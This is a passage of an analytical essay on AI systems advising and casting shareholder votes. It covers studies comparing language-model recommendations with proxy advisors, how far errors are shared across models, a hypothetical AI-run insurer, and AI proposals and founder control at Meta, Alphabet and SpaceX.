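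How often the AI agreed with ISS depended heavily on how ISS had written its guidelines. From 2013 onwards, it agreed on every proposal where the guideline was to vote in favor without exceptions. Where the guideline was to decide case by case, it agreed on about 62% over the whole period. It agreed on 99.5% of proposals to elect every director annually, 61% of those for an independent chair, and only half of those asking executives to hold their shares for longer.

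One of the share-retention proposals, at Abbott Laboratories, suggests a reason. The shareholders wanted senior executives to keep 75% of the shares they earned until retirement. ISS's guideline lists several factors, including whether the company already has rigorous ownership rules, which for a chief executive means holding shares worth at least ten times base salary. Abbott's statement says its chief executive must own 175,000 shares, but neither side's text gives the salary or the share price, so the model couldn't tell whether Abbott met that standard from the text it was given. An ISS analyst, or an AI system with access to the rest of the proxy statement, could look the numbers up.

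An AI recommendation that differs from ISS's isn't always a mistake. Between 2010 and 2012, ISS opposed about three in ten of the proposals that its guidelines, as collected by Lee and Souther, called for supporting without exception. The AI mostly followed the guidelines and was marked wrong when ISS opposed the proposal. ISS may have departed from its own policy. However, the number of unconditional "for" rules in the collection jumps from 3 in 2009 to 25 in 2010 and drops from 27 to 1 in 2013, so the documents for 2010 to 2012 may have been summaries that left out the conditions.

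### What a 75% match is worth

ISS and the AI both support most shareholder proposals, so they would often agree even if the AI hadn't read anything. The table breaks down the 4,566 answers with guidelines.

| | ISS "for" | ISS "against" |
|---|---|---|
| AI "for" | 3,127 | 599 |
| AI "against" | 541 | 299 |

1. ISS said "for" on 80.3% of the proposals and the AI on 81.6%.
2. If the two were unrelated, both would say "for" on 0.803 × 0.816 = 65.6% of proposals.
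3. Both would say "against" on 0.197 × 0.184 = 3.6%.
4. Chance alone therefore gives 69.2% agreement.

The AI's agreement with ISS was about 6 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 31. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the first number by the second and gives 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that always answered "for" would have matched ISS on 80.3% of the proposals, more than the AI did, but it would have missed every proposal that ISS opposed, while the AI identified a third of them.

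The AI had a lower match rate with Glass Lewis, but it beat chance by 9 points. Using that firm's guidelines, it matched the firm's recommendations on 64.4% of 2,164 proposals. Glass Lewis supported 60% of them, so the expected match rate by chance was 55.5%.

Lee and Souther credit the guidelines with raising the AI's match with ISS from 71.7% to 75.0%, but the two figures cover different proposals. The first includes 619 proposals that had no guideline, on which the AI matched ISS only 42.8% of the time. On the other 4,566, it had already matched ISS 75.6% of the time without seeing a guideline. With guidelines, the AI recommended voting against proposals more often. It opposed 33% of the proposals ISS opposed, up from 19%, and also opposed a few more that ISS supported. Its margin over chance rose from under 3 percentage points to nearly 6, even though its match rate on these proposals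 fell slightly, from 75.6% to 75.0%.

### Could the model have remembered the answers?

Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and its training text probably includes news about many of the companies and votes in the sample. A model trained on news of how a dispute ended can give the "right" answer without weighing the arguments. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, because the test includes information that nobody had at the time.

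Lee and Souther told the model to use only information from before the date of the proxy statement, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. In a better test, they deleted the names of all organizations from the texts, and the match rose slightly, to 73.3% without guidelines and 76.1% with them. They also asked the model to act as a fund manager instead of a proxy analyst, in case the word "proxy" prompted it to recall ISS's past advice, and the match fell only to 72.2%. ISS sells its recommendations to clients, so most of them were probably never in the training text.

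These tests make it unlikely that the model was reproducing memorized ISS recommendations, but they don't rule out subtler hindsight. A 175,000-share requirement in a proposal could still identify Abbott, and the data used to train a model in 2024 would show which governance reforms later became normal. Lee and Souther also report the name-free test only for agreement with ISS, and hindsight could affect their other results more.

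### Shareholder support, consultants and later incidents

Among proposals that ISS supported, those the AI also supported won 40.2% of the vote on average, and those it opposed won 33.9%. Among proposals that ISS opposed, the averages were 12.9% and 9.2%. So the AI's answer adds information about shareholders' views beyond ISS's recommendation.

However, most of the gap comes from differences in what the proposals were about. When Lee and Souther compared proposals of the same type and controlled for differences between companies, an AI "for" was associated with 1.3 points more support, and an ISS "for" with 19.6 points more. The extra support associated with an AI "for" was about the same, 1.4 points, among mutual funds that had departed from ISS's advice on more than 5% of their votes. Investors read ISS's advice, so part of the 19.6 points reflects its influence on their votes, but nobody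 saw the AI's answers, so they can only have predicted the vote.

Lee and Souther's next test bears on whether proxy advisors are independent of the companies they judge. About 11% of the proposals with guidelines were at companies whose proxy statements disclosed hiring a governance consultant. At those companies, the AI supported a proposal that ISS opposed 19.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% elsewhere. Lee and Souther do not claim that hiring a consultant secures favourable advice, because companies seldom name the consultant and those that hire one may differ in other ways. The AI is also an unreliable benchmark here. It disagrees with ISS on a quarter of all proposals, sometimes because ISS has facts that the model lacks, and a company with a consultant may be better at getting such facts to ISS. When the researchers used Glass Lewis's recommendations and guidelines instead, the difference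 disappeared after they controlled for company and proposal characteristics.

Lee and Souther also counted serious incidents at companies in the year after an environmental or social proposal failed. Companies where the AI had recommended voting for the proposal had 1.4 to 2 times as many incidents, depending on the statistical model. ISS's recommendations did not predict incidents. This is their most striking result, but taken alone it is the one I would trust least. It rests on about 300 proposals, and there is no similar result for governance incidents. A model trained on news of a later scandal would also produce this pattern.

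### Models trained on share prices

An AI could look for the vote that makes the company more valuable instead of copying a proxy advisor. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *The AI Proxy Advisor*. It combines three kinds of statistical prediction model, which learn from past votes how share prices moved after different types of proposal passed or failed. Its inputs are the proposal's topic, who proposed it, and company facts such as size, debt, profits, dividend and governance score. It isn't a language model and doesn't read the proposals.

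1. For each proposal, the system predicts the company's abnormal return over the three days around the meeting if the proposal passes. An abnormal return is the part of a share price change that general market movements don't explain.
2. It makes the same prediction for the case where the proposal fails.
3. It recommends whichever result has the higher prediction. If it expects a rise of 0.4% after a yes and a fall of 0.3% after a no, it recommends "for".

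The system's final test used votes from 2020 to 2024, and it was trained only on data from earlier years, so look-ahead bias is much less of a problem than with a language model.

The researchers kept only contested proposals, those that won between 30% and 70% of the vote. Investors can predict most results, so the share price already reflects them. The closer the vote, the harder the result is to predict and the more it depends on chance. The table compares share prices after votes that matched the AI's recommendation with share prices after votes that went against it.

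| Distance from the majority line | Votes | Extra three-day return when the result matched the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 points | 2,053 | 0.47 points |
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Within 2.5 points | 181 | 1.51 points |

The average across all their versions is about one percentage point. Most of it comes from avoiding losses, since prices hardly moved when the result matched the AI and fell by 0.4% to 0.9% when it didn't. Results that matched ISS or Glass Lewis brought no reliable gain, and adding ISS's recommendations to the system's inputs did not improve it. (The researchers had to infer both firms' recommendations from funds' voting records, which may blur the comparison.)

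The system recommends voting against 78% of these proposals. Bakker and colleagues don't report how a rule that rejected every proposal would have performed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from identifying which proposals to reject and how much from rejecting most of them.

They also report that the results of contested votes matched the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, Glass Lewis's 50% and ISS's 28%. They take this as a sign that shareholders recognize valuable proposals better than the advisors do, but the support rates suggest a more mundane explanation.

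| Contested proposals, 2020–2024 | Passed | AI "for" | ISS "for" | Glass Lewis "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by shareholders | 16% | 12% | 91% | 69% |
| Proposed by management | 87% | 29% | 20% | 49% |

Given these rates, vote results would match the AI's recommendations by chance on about 76% of shareholder proposals and 35% of management proposals. They actually matched on 78% and 35%. Shareholders and the AI agree on shareholder proposals mainly because both reject most of them.

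ISS's 28% is low because the sample includes only contested votes. A pay plan that ISS supports usually wins by too wide a margin to count as contested, so the management proposals in the sample are mostly ones ISS opposed. Management won most of those anyway, so ISS was usually on the losing side.

### Is a three-day return a fair test of a vote?

The price reaction to a close vote can be used to estimate a proposal's value. Suppose passing a proposal would add 2% to a company's value and investors think it has a 50% chance of passing. The price already includes half the gain, so it rises 1% if the proposal passes and falls 1% if it fails. The difference between the two outcomes is the full 2%. If investors had been 95% sure the proposal would pass, the price would rise by only 0.1% when it did.

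The method also works only if chance decides close votes, but earlier research found that management wins a suspicious number of them. Bakker and colleagues looked for bunching on one side of the majority line and found none, though they pooled management's and shareholders' proposals. A board wants its own proposals to land just above the line and shareholders' proposals just below it, so the two kinds of bunching could cancel out.

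Other news often comes out at annual meetings, and one price reaction may reflect several contested votes. The second problem doesn't seem to explain the gain, which rose to about 1.2 points when the researchers excluded meetings where only some contested results matched the AI's recommendations.

A harder problem, which also weakens takeovers, is that a share price can't reflect a fault nobody has found. A proposal for closer supervision of a risky business might look like a pointless cost until it prevents a disaster. Bakker and colleagues partly address this by looking at company performance in the year after the vote. Companies where the result had matched the AI's recommendation saw faster growth in sales, profit margins and output per worker, but their return on equity, investment and market value relative to assets did not improve detectably.

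Over 180 trading days, the gap in share returns reached 13 percentage points among the closest votes where the system had predicted the largest differences. A single vote is unlikely to have had so large an effect, especially since many of these votes are advisory, and the gap fits poorly with the flat result for market value. The group is also small, drawn from the 181 votes within 2.5 points of the passing threshold. The three-day figure is more credible.

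Even a correct price reaction measures only the gain to one company's shareholders, so it can mislead an index fund that owns both companies in a merger. Some savers also have aims besides money, so Bakker and colleagues describe their recommendations as a benchmark for value, not as instructions on how to vote.

An investor using the system would also have to know beforehand which votes will be close. The researchers trained a second version to predict results, and it was right on 97.6% of all proposals, 88% of shareholder proposals and 81% of contested ones. Management's side won about 86% of contested votes from 2020 to 2024, so always predicting a win for management would probably have been more accurate on those votes. When the researchers used predicted instead of actual results to select the close votes, the gain was still between 0.6 and 1.4 points in the narrower groups, but in the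 widest group it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Older and newer models

Early trials quickly became outdated. *Outsourcing Voting to AI* describes a 2023 trial in which Wang had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write a scoring system for corporate governance. The model could process only a limited amount of text at a time, failed to retain weights it had set earlier in the conversation and made arithmetic errors. It also gave positive weights to poison pills and staggered boards, so a company would have scored higher for having these takeover defences. These faults are a reason to check a model's work, but they are poor evidence of what models can do now.

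Lee and Souther's test is also becoming dated. Llama 3.3 had to answer without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use, and it saw two short statements instead of a whole proxy statement. A newer model could well do better, but that isn't guaranteed. Alibaba's Qwen3, released nine months after Llama 3.3, matched ISS on only 66% of proposals when given the guidelines.

Some evidence on more recent chatbots comes from stock picking. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The chatbots misunderstood financial concepts, carried early mistakes through to their conclusions and relied on outdated or invented information. Their forecasts improved when they had official company filings, and with guidance and supervision they could beat the market. Voting systems that work from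 filings should benefit in the same way, but judging a pay plan may differ too much from picking a stock for the results to carry over.

In a summary for ECGI, Lee and Souther propose using AI to check whether proxy advisors follow their own guidelines, not to replace them. An asset manager instead needs to know whether its AI follows the manager's policy. For clear rules, it can compare the AI's answers with the facts. Judgement calls have no single correct answer, so the manager could ask two experienced analysts to vote separately on the same items. If the analysts agree with each other 80% of the time and the AI agrees with each of them 78% of the time, the AI does about as well as another analyst would. If the analysts agree with each other 95% of the time, an AI that agrees with each of them 78% of the time is making a lot of mistakes. The test would have to use meetings held after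 the model's training ended, because the training data might include the results of earlier votes.

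## Do AI voting tools share the same biases and errors?

An asset manager can test how often its own AI system is wrong, but not whether other managers' systems are wrong about the same items. Shared errors matter because shareholders decide by majority. If one fund votes against a director by mistake and another votes for her by mistake, the two errors cancel out, but the same error made by fifty funds can decide the result.

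### Four chatbots and nearly 50 proxy contests

The most direct test so far comes from *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), by the communications consultancy Kekst CNC. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in proxy contests from 2023 to 2025, then compared their answers with the proxy advisors' recommendations and the actual results. The table adds figures on support for activists from Ervine's *Proxy Voting* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

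| | For the company's nominees | For the activist's nominees | Remainder, mostly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots, on average | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Shareholders | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Activists won at least one seat in 41% of the contests, so the 14% presumably counts outright wins.

The chatbots backed companies much less often than either advisor did. The gap with Glass Lewis was 18 percentage points. Only 3 of those points came from backing activists outright more often, and the other 15 came from split recommendations, which support some nominees from each side. Shareholders split their votes even more often than the chatbots did, so the chatbots' rate of split recommendations was closer to the actual results than the advisors' rate was.

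Support for companies ranged from 23% at Gemini to 41% at Perplexity. If 37% is a simple average of the four chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude must also have been at about 41%, which makes Gemini the outlier. When the researchers repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, a chatbot changed its vote at least once in 38% of contests. Two shareholders who ask the same chatbot the same question could therefore get opposite advice.

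Estin, Capuano and Fallati, who wrote the report, belong to a team that advises companies in such contests, and a finding that chatbots lean towards activists makes that advice easier to sell. The sample is also small, so a gap of 19 points is only nine or ten contests. And nobody knows which side deserved to win, so the test can't show that the chatbots were wrong.

Because the researchers gave the chatbots no voting policy, Ervine thinks the results mainly indicate what a chatbot would tell an individual shareholder. She quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who objects that the test should be whether an AI reflects an investor's own policy, because "default settings produce default answers". An asset manager's system has a policy, but it may fall back on the model's defaults wherever the policy leaves room for judgement.

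### Where the chatbots found their reasons

The chatbots' most common reason for supporting either side was that ISS or Glass Lewis had recommended it. Well over half of all answers treated the advisors' views as decisive. When Claude supported a company, it almost always cited an advisor's support.

An investor who stops paying for ISS and asks a chatbot instead may therefore still get part of ISS's opinion. For example, if ISS supports an activist, the activist may quote the recommendation in a press release, which the chatbot may find when it searches the web. The investor would then see what looks like an independent analysis that agrees with ISS. Press releases made up nearly a third of the chatbots' citations, while leading news outlets made up 6%.

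A citation doesn't prove that the source changed the chatbot's answer. The chatbots backed companies far less often than ISS did, so they weren't simply repeating its recommendations. Hu and Zhao (2026) tested copying more directly in *Fin-Bias*, using 8,868 reports in which a stock analyst rates a company as bullish, neutral or bearish and explains why. The first sentence of each report states the rating. They gave language models the full report, the report without that sentence, and the report with a false rating in its place.

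OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the analyst's rating 87.4% of the time without the sentence and 94.6% of the time with it. So one sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) removed more than half of the model's disagreements with the analyst. Models also moved towards false ratings, even when these contradicted the rest of the report.

The analysts' ratings correctly predicted later share returns about a third of the time, about as often as random guessing among three ratings would. About 72% of the ratings were bullish and almost none were bearish. Models that saw the ratings did about as well as the analysts. Without the ratings, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse.

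Although stock ratings differ from votes, an asset manager could run the same experiment on its voting system by deleting every mention of ISS and Glass Lewis from the documents and counting how many of the system's recommendations change. Limiting the system to official filings would be only a partial safeguard, because both sides in a proxy contest have to file their campaign letters with the SEC, and those letters also quote favourable recommendations from proxy advisors.

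### A shared leaning on environmental and social questions

Language models may also share leanings without copying anyone's recommendation. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) gave ten models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral two surveys written for human investors. The first three rows of the table compare the models with professional portfolio managers, and the last compares them with individual US investors.

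| Question | Human investors | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Financial importance of environmental and social issues (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Expected share performance of companies with a good record on them (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Expected share performance of companies with a poor record (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Expected yearly return of ESG portfolios over ten years | 5.20% | 6.60% |

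The models' return forecasts also varied far less than those of individual investors, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 for the investors. Part of this gap is because Li and Yu chose settings that reduce randomness, but those settings can't explain why models from different companies gave such similar answers.

The models' survey answers may not predict their votes, because a clear rule in a manager's policy would override their leaning on environmental and social issues. The leaning would have more effect under a rule such as "support the proposal if the issue is financially material", because the models rate these issues as more material than most investors do. A third of the portfolio managers refused to give up any return for environmental or social gains, but none of the ten models chose that answer. This could become a legal problem for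 a pension plan, because US pension law requires votes to serve members' financial benefit.

Li and Yu also found signs that professionals who use these tools show the same leaning. They ran more than 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 through software that detects AI-written text. After analysts began using language models, they became more likely to recommend shares in companies with high ESG scores. Other changes in their work at the same time might explain the shift, but this is the closest evidence of AI moving many financial judgements in one direction.

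AI models may also lean the same way because of the sources they can access. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's 2026 general election in which five AI models all recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could access. Press releases could have a similar effect in proxy contests.

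### What shared errors do to a majority

Shared AI advice can weaken a majority just as shared proxy advice does in Malenko and Malenko's model. Suppose eleven shareholders have one vote each, and each judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11

If eleven voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven copy one AI model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Partial copying also removes most of the accuracy gained from majority voting.

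| Voters who copy the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 or more | 70% |

If five voters copy a model, its choice wins when at least one of the other six agrees. A wrong choice therefore loses only if all six vote correctly, which happens 12% of the time.

Copying also makes a result look more certain than it is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)^d) when voters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, where *d* is the winning margin in votes. An 11–0 vote would be right 99.99% of the time, and a 6–5 vote only 70%. But if all 11 voters copied one model with the same accuracy, every vote would be 11–0 and still right only 70% of the time. So 92% support for a pay plan is strong evidence for the plan only if shareholders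 reached their views separately.

Most investors would neither copy one model nor judge in complete isolation. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. The formula gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as the correlated group's. With *n* = 50 and *r* = 0.5, that is 50 / 25.5, or about two.

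If fifty voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one voter is wrong rises from 30% to 65% when another is wrong. Using an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), their majority would be right about 73% of the time, compared with more than 99% if they were independent. More voters would barely help, because a group with correlation *r* can never be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent voters, which is two in this case. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to only about ten independent members.

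All of this depends on each voter being right more often than not. If a misleading filing left every shareholder with a 40% chance of judging correctly, the majority of eleven independent voters would be right about 25% of the time, and adding more voters would lower that chance further.

### How alike are the errors of different models?

Investors who use different AI models may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may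 therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

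Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli treated whatever most of 100 people chose as the right answer. But the result held for two other sets of sentences, for different prompts, and when the models reasoned step by step. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

A test on legal questions is closer to reading a proxy statement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

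These results suggest that the illustrative correlation of 0.5 is somewhat high for different models but not absurd. At Kohli's 0.39, fifty voters would be worth about 2.5 independent ones. But the results measure models' answers, not shareholders' votes. Managers add their own policies and analysts, which should make their errors less alike than the models'. Human voters aren't independent either, especially when many follow the same proxy advisor.

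### Many views or a few models?

In *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen (2026) expect more asset managers to bring voting in-house and gradually add AI, which could split votes further. Paul, Weiss also expects AI to make it cheaper to write a separate policy for each fund.

According to Crozier and colleagues, ISS now sells Gov360, a research product without vote recommendations, and Custom Lens, which lets clients change the data and analysis behind their recommendations. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the Big Three's split stewardship teams adopt distinct policies, but Crozier and colleagues find that the teams often still vote the same way.

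Estin and colleagues predict the opposite. Most small and midsize institutions can't afford a system like JPMorgan's, so those that want AI will use the same few chatbots as everyone else. Even large managers' own systems will probably run on a few companies' models. Investors would then replace two proxy advisors with a handful of AI developers, none of which publishes voting guidelines or has to explain a recommendation to the company concerned.

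Both forecasts can be right, because one concerns voting policies and the other concerns the software that reads the documents. Suppose fifty managers use the same model. Twenty allow a director four board seats, twenty allow five and ten allow six. A director has four seats, but the model adds two held by someone with the same name and counts six. The forty managers who allow four or five seats then vote against her by mistake. A proxy advisor's miscount reaches clients with custom policies in the same way. On judgement calls such as pay, a vague policy would leave more to the model, and a shared bias could matter as much as a shared mistake.

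Using one model doesn't always produce identical errors, though. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single AI model in three ways to classify speakers at council meetings, giving it different examples and context each time. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Managers that feed a model their own research may gain some independence in the same way. The instability in Kekst CNC's test is less useful for this. If a chatbot's answers vary randomly from day to day, the votes of many investors who follow it will average out to its usual answer, including any bias in it.

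No public data yet show that AI has made funds vote alike. Similar votes alone wouldn't prove it, since funds may agree because they all made the right choice. Researchers would need to know which managers use which model and check whether those managers' votes became more similar after they adopted it, especially on items where the model had a fact wrong. Funds have to publish their votes but not what software they use to decide them, and JPMorgan hasn't named the model in Proxy IQ. Requiring managers to disclose the model they use would make this test possible at little expense.

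### Writing for machine readers

Companies have begun to get advice on writing for AI. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues tell boards to use consistent terms, clear cross-references and plain explanations of anything unusual, so that key reasons are "hard to misread". These changes also help human readers and could prevent errors like the one about a director's board seats.

Kekst CNC's advice is more about persuasion. It recommends treating AI models as carefully as proxy advisors and relying on press releases, since the chatbots often cited them. Estin and colleagues also ask whether companies and activists should publish more press releases during a contest, and call for further testing. If publishing more did sway the models, the side with more money for publicity would gain an advantage unrelated to how well the company is run.

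Proxy advisors face a similar problem, because companies adjusted executive pay to fit the advisors' policies before the first pay votes. But an advisor publishes its rules, and its analysts can notice when a company meets a rule's wording but not its purpose. A chatbot's criteria are unpublished and may change with the next version. A company also gains more from writing to suit a model when more investors rely on it, so shared models would make this kind of influence easier as well as spreading errors.

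Some companies also use language models to draft their filings, according to research that Li and Yu cite. If investors' systems run on similar models, they may not flag an omission or a flattering phrase that a company's model produced. An investor could check the filing with a second model, but Kohli's results suggest that it would often miss the same things. An analyst who reads the filing and checks it against other records is more independent, as long as the analyst hasn't already seen the AI's answer.

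## Can shareholders discipline a company that AI largely runs?

An investor may find a problem by checking a company's filing against other records. Shareholders can discipline the company only if they also judge how serious the problem is, agree with enough other holders to win a vote, and enforce a change.

### A hidden fault at an insurer

Larkfield is a hypothetical insurer that covers builders against injury claims, many of which take years to arrive. People hold the formal offices, while AI systems set prices, settle claims, estimate future claims, and draft the accounts and board papers. Larkfield has a billion shares, each carrying one vote and trading at $20. The Big Three own 22% of the shares and use AI to read Larkfield's reports.

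Larkfield sells $10 billion of policies a year. Its AI predicts that they will eventually cost $9 billion, so Larkfield reports a yearly profit of $1 billion. The true cost will be $10.5 billion, because the AI was trained on data from years with unusually few accidents, so Larkfield is losing $500 million a year. After three years, the gap between reported and true results is $4.5 billion, or $4.50 a share, and the share price does not reflect it.

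The first clue is in Larkfield's filings, which show that by the end of the third year it has paid $3.15 billion on the first year's policies. That is 35% of the expected total, compared with the usual 30% at rival insurers. An investor's AI could make this comparison for every listed insurer in minutes. But suppose a manager screens 1,000 companies, 20 of them have a hidden fault, and the software flags 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 65, of which only 16 have a fault. People still decide how sensitive to make the screen and which companies to pursue. If the investor's AI runs on the same model as Larkfield's, it may also accept the assumption that caused the fault.

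The stewardship team must then judge what the 35% means. Larkfield's estimate may be too low, or Larkfield may pay claims faster than its rivals. Larkfield gives the second explanation in a reply that its AI drafted, and nothing in the filings contradicts it. The number and size of unsettled claims would show which explanation is right, but only Larkfield has those figures. The team has to decide whether to believe the reply or press the directors for an outside actuary, a specialist who estimates future claims. A voting policy about board seats and pay doesn't help with that decision.

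The team has little financial reason to press the company. If its manager holds 8% of Larkfield, the fault costs savers $40 million a year and the manager $16,000 in fees. Exposing the fault would also make the share price fall at once, and an index fund can't sell beforehand. A short seller would profit from that fall and may well expose the fault first.

Even if several fund managers are worried, they still have to agree. Each manager's AI analysis is private, so none of them knows whether the others have the same doubts. Pressing Larkfield together could also make them ineligible for the short disclosure form for passive investors. The Big Three would cast about 27.5% of the votes, so they would need roughly 31% of the remaining votes for a majority. People at these firms decide whether to announce a vote in advance or back an activist who makes the case publicly.

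Suppose shareholders win, and the head of the board's audit committee leaves. The new director will receive papers from the same AI system. The board could stop selling policies for three months while an actuary checks the estimates. According to Larkfield's accounts, the pause would cost $250 million in profit, but it would actually save $125 million. Directors who trust the accounts will refuse, while any who doubt them will have to overrule the system on little evidence and will need staff who can price policies without it. If Larkfield no longer employs such staff, shareholders can't credibly threaten to have the system shut down.

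### What owners have asked for so far

Shareholders have voted on AI proposals mainly at three companies. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Average support fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

| Subject of the proposal | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
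|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | Alphabet | no figure | 7.4% |
| Risks from improper use of outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Risks from improper use of outside data in AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | no figure | 3.7% |

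Support barely changed for proposals that were resubmitted, so the average probably fell because shareholders liked the newer proposals less. The audit committee proposal comes closest to addressing who supervises AI. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, it concerned AI risks to the human rights of users and others. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It also thinks some may worry that audit committees already have too much to do.

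Glass Lewis describes no shareholder proposals about how many of a company's own management decisions AI makes or prepares. The proposals it does describe show how much shareholders want to know about AI products, data and energy use, and are only indirect evidence about an AI-run firm.

In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals of all kinds from its ballot, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026, after the SEC's staff stopped judging most exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

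### Did an AI proposal at Meta win 27%?

UAO Research (2026), which writes for very large, diversified investors, reported that the best-supported AI proposal at Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026 won about 27% of the vote. Meta's official count, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), shows that the proposal with 27.1% asked for a yearly vote on executive pay. The best-supported AI proposal, which concerned outside data, won 10.2%. UAO Research says its note was AI-assisted and reviewed by its editors. AI may not have caused the mistake, but a reader could have caught it by checking the filing.

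Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds most of the votes, so support among other shareholders was higher than 10.2%. Meta (2026) lists his shares in its proxy statement.

1. Zuckerberg has 341,823,978 shares with ten votes each and 639,347 with one vote, which makes 3,418,879,127 votes, or 60.8% of the total.
2. The AI data proposal received 503,719,383 votes for and 4,446,931,952 against. The votes for and the abstentions together are far fewer than Zuckerberg's, so most of his must have gone against it. The calculation assumes that all of them did.
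3. Without his votes, there were 1,028,052,825 against.
4. Support among the others was 503,719,383 / (503,719,383 + 1,028,052,825) = 32.9%.

| Proposal at Meta | All votes | Without Zuckerberg's |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on outside data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

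*Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter, makes the same adjustment and gets the same figures.

Zuckerberg's control did not decide the votes on AI proposals. About two thirds of the votes other than his also went against the data proposal, so it would have failed even with one vote per share. In 2026, AI proposals also failed at Amazon, where each share has one vote, and none got above 18.4%. Zuckerberg's votes did decide the yearly pay vote and the proposal for equal voting rights.

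Zuckerberg's votes also protected a director, John Elkann, who won 82.7% of the vote but only 44.6% without them. Elkann had attended at least 70% of meetings but less than the 75% that many investors expect. Most other holders, who had not agreed on AI data, judged this problem serious and voted the same way, but they still could not enforce a change.

Alphabet's founders hold 52.9% of its votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support for one share, one vote would rise from 31% to 96% without the ten-vote shares. Support for the AI data proposal among Alphabet's other holders was about 30%, based on a rough version of the Meta calculation.

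### Who controls the AI developers

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also includes his AI business, xAI, listed on 12 June 2026 with ten-vote shares for insiders. Reports put Musk's share of the votes at 79% (Fortune, 2026), 83.8% (To Vima, *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*) and 85.1% (investingLive, *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control*, 2026). The figures may describe different moments before and after the sale of new shares, but any of them is enough to win every ordinary vote.

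Other terms weaken the remaining checks:

- Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes Lucian Bebchuk, who called this "not common" because boards usually keep that power.
- Many disputes have to go to private arbitration, and shareholders give up class actions, in which many small claimants sue together. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) reports that the prospectus itself warns that such terms may discourage claims. Someone who has lost $1,000 won't hire a lawyer alone.
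- SpaceX has adopted Texas law and stricter rules on shareholder proposals.

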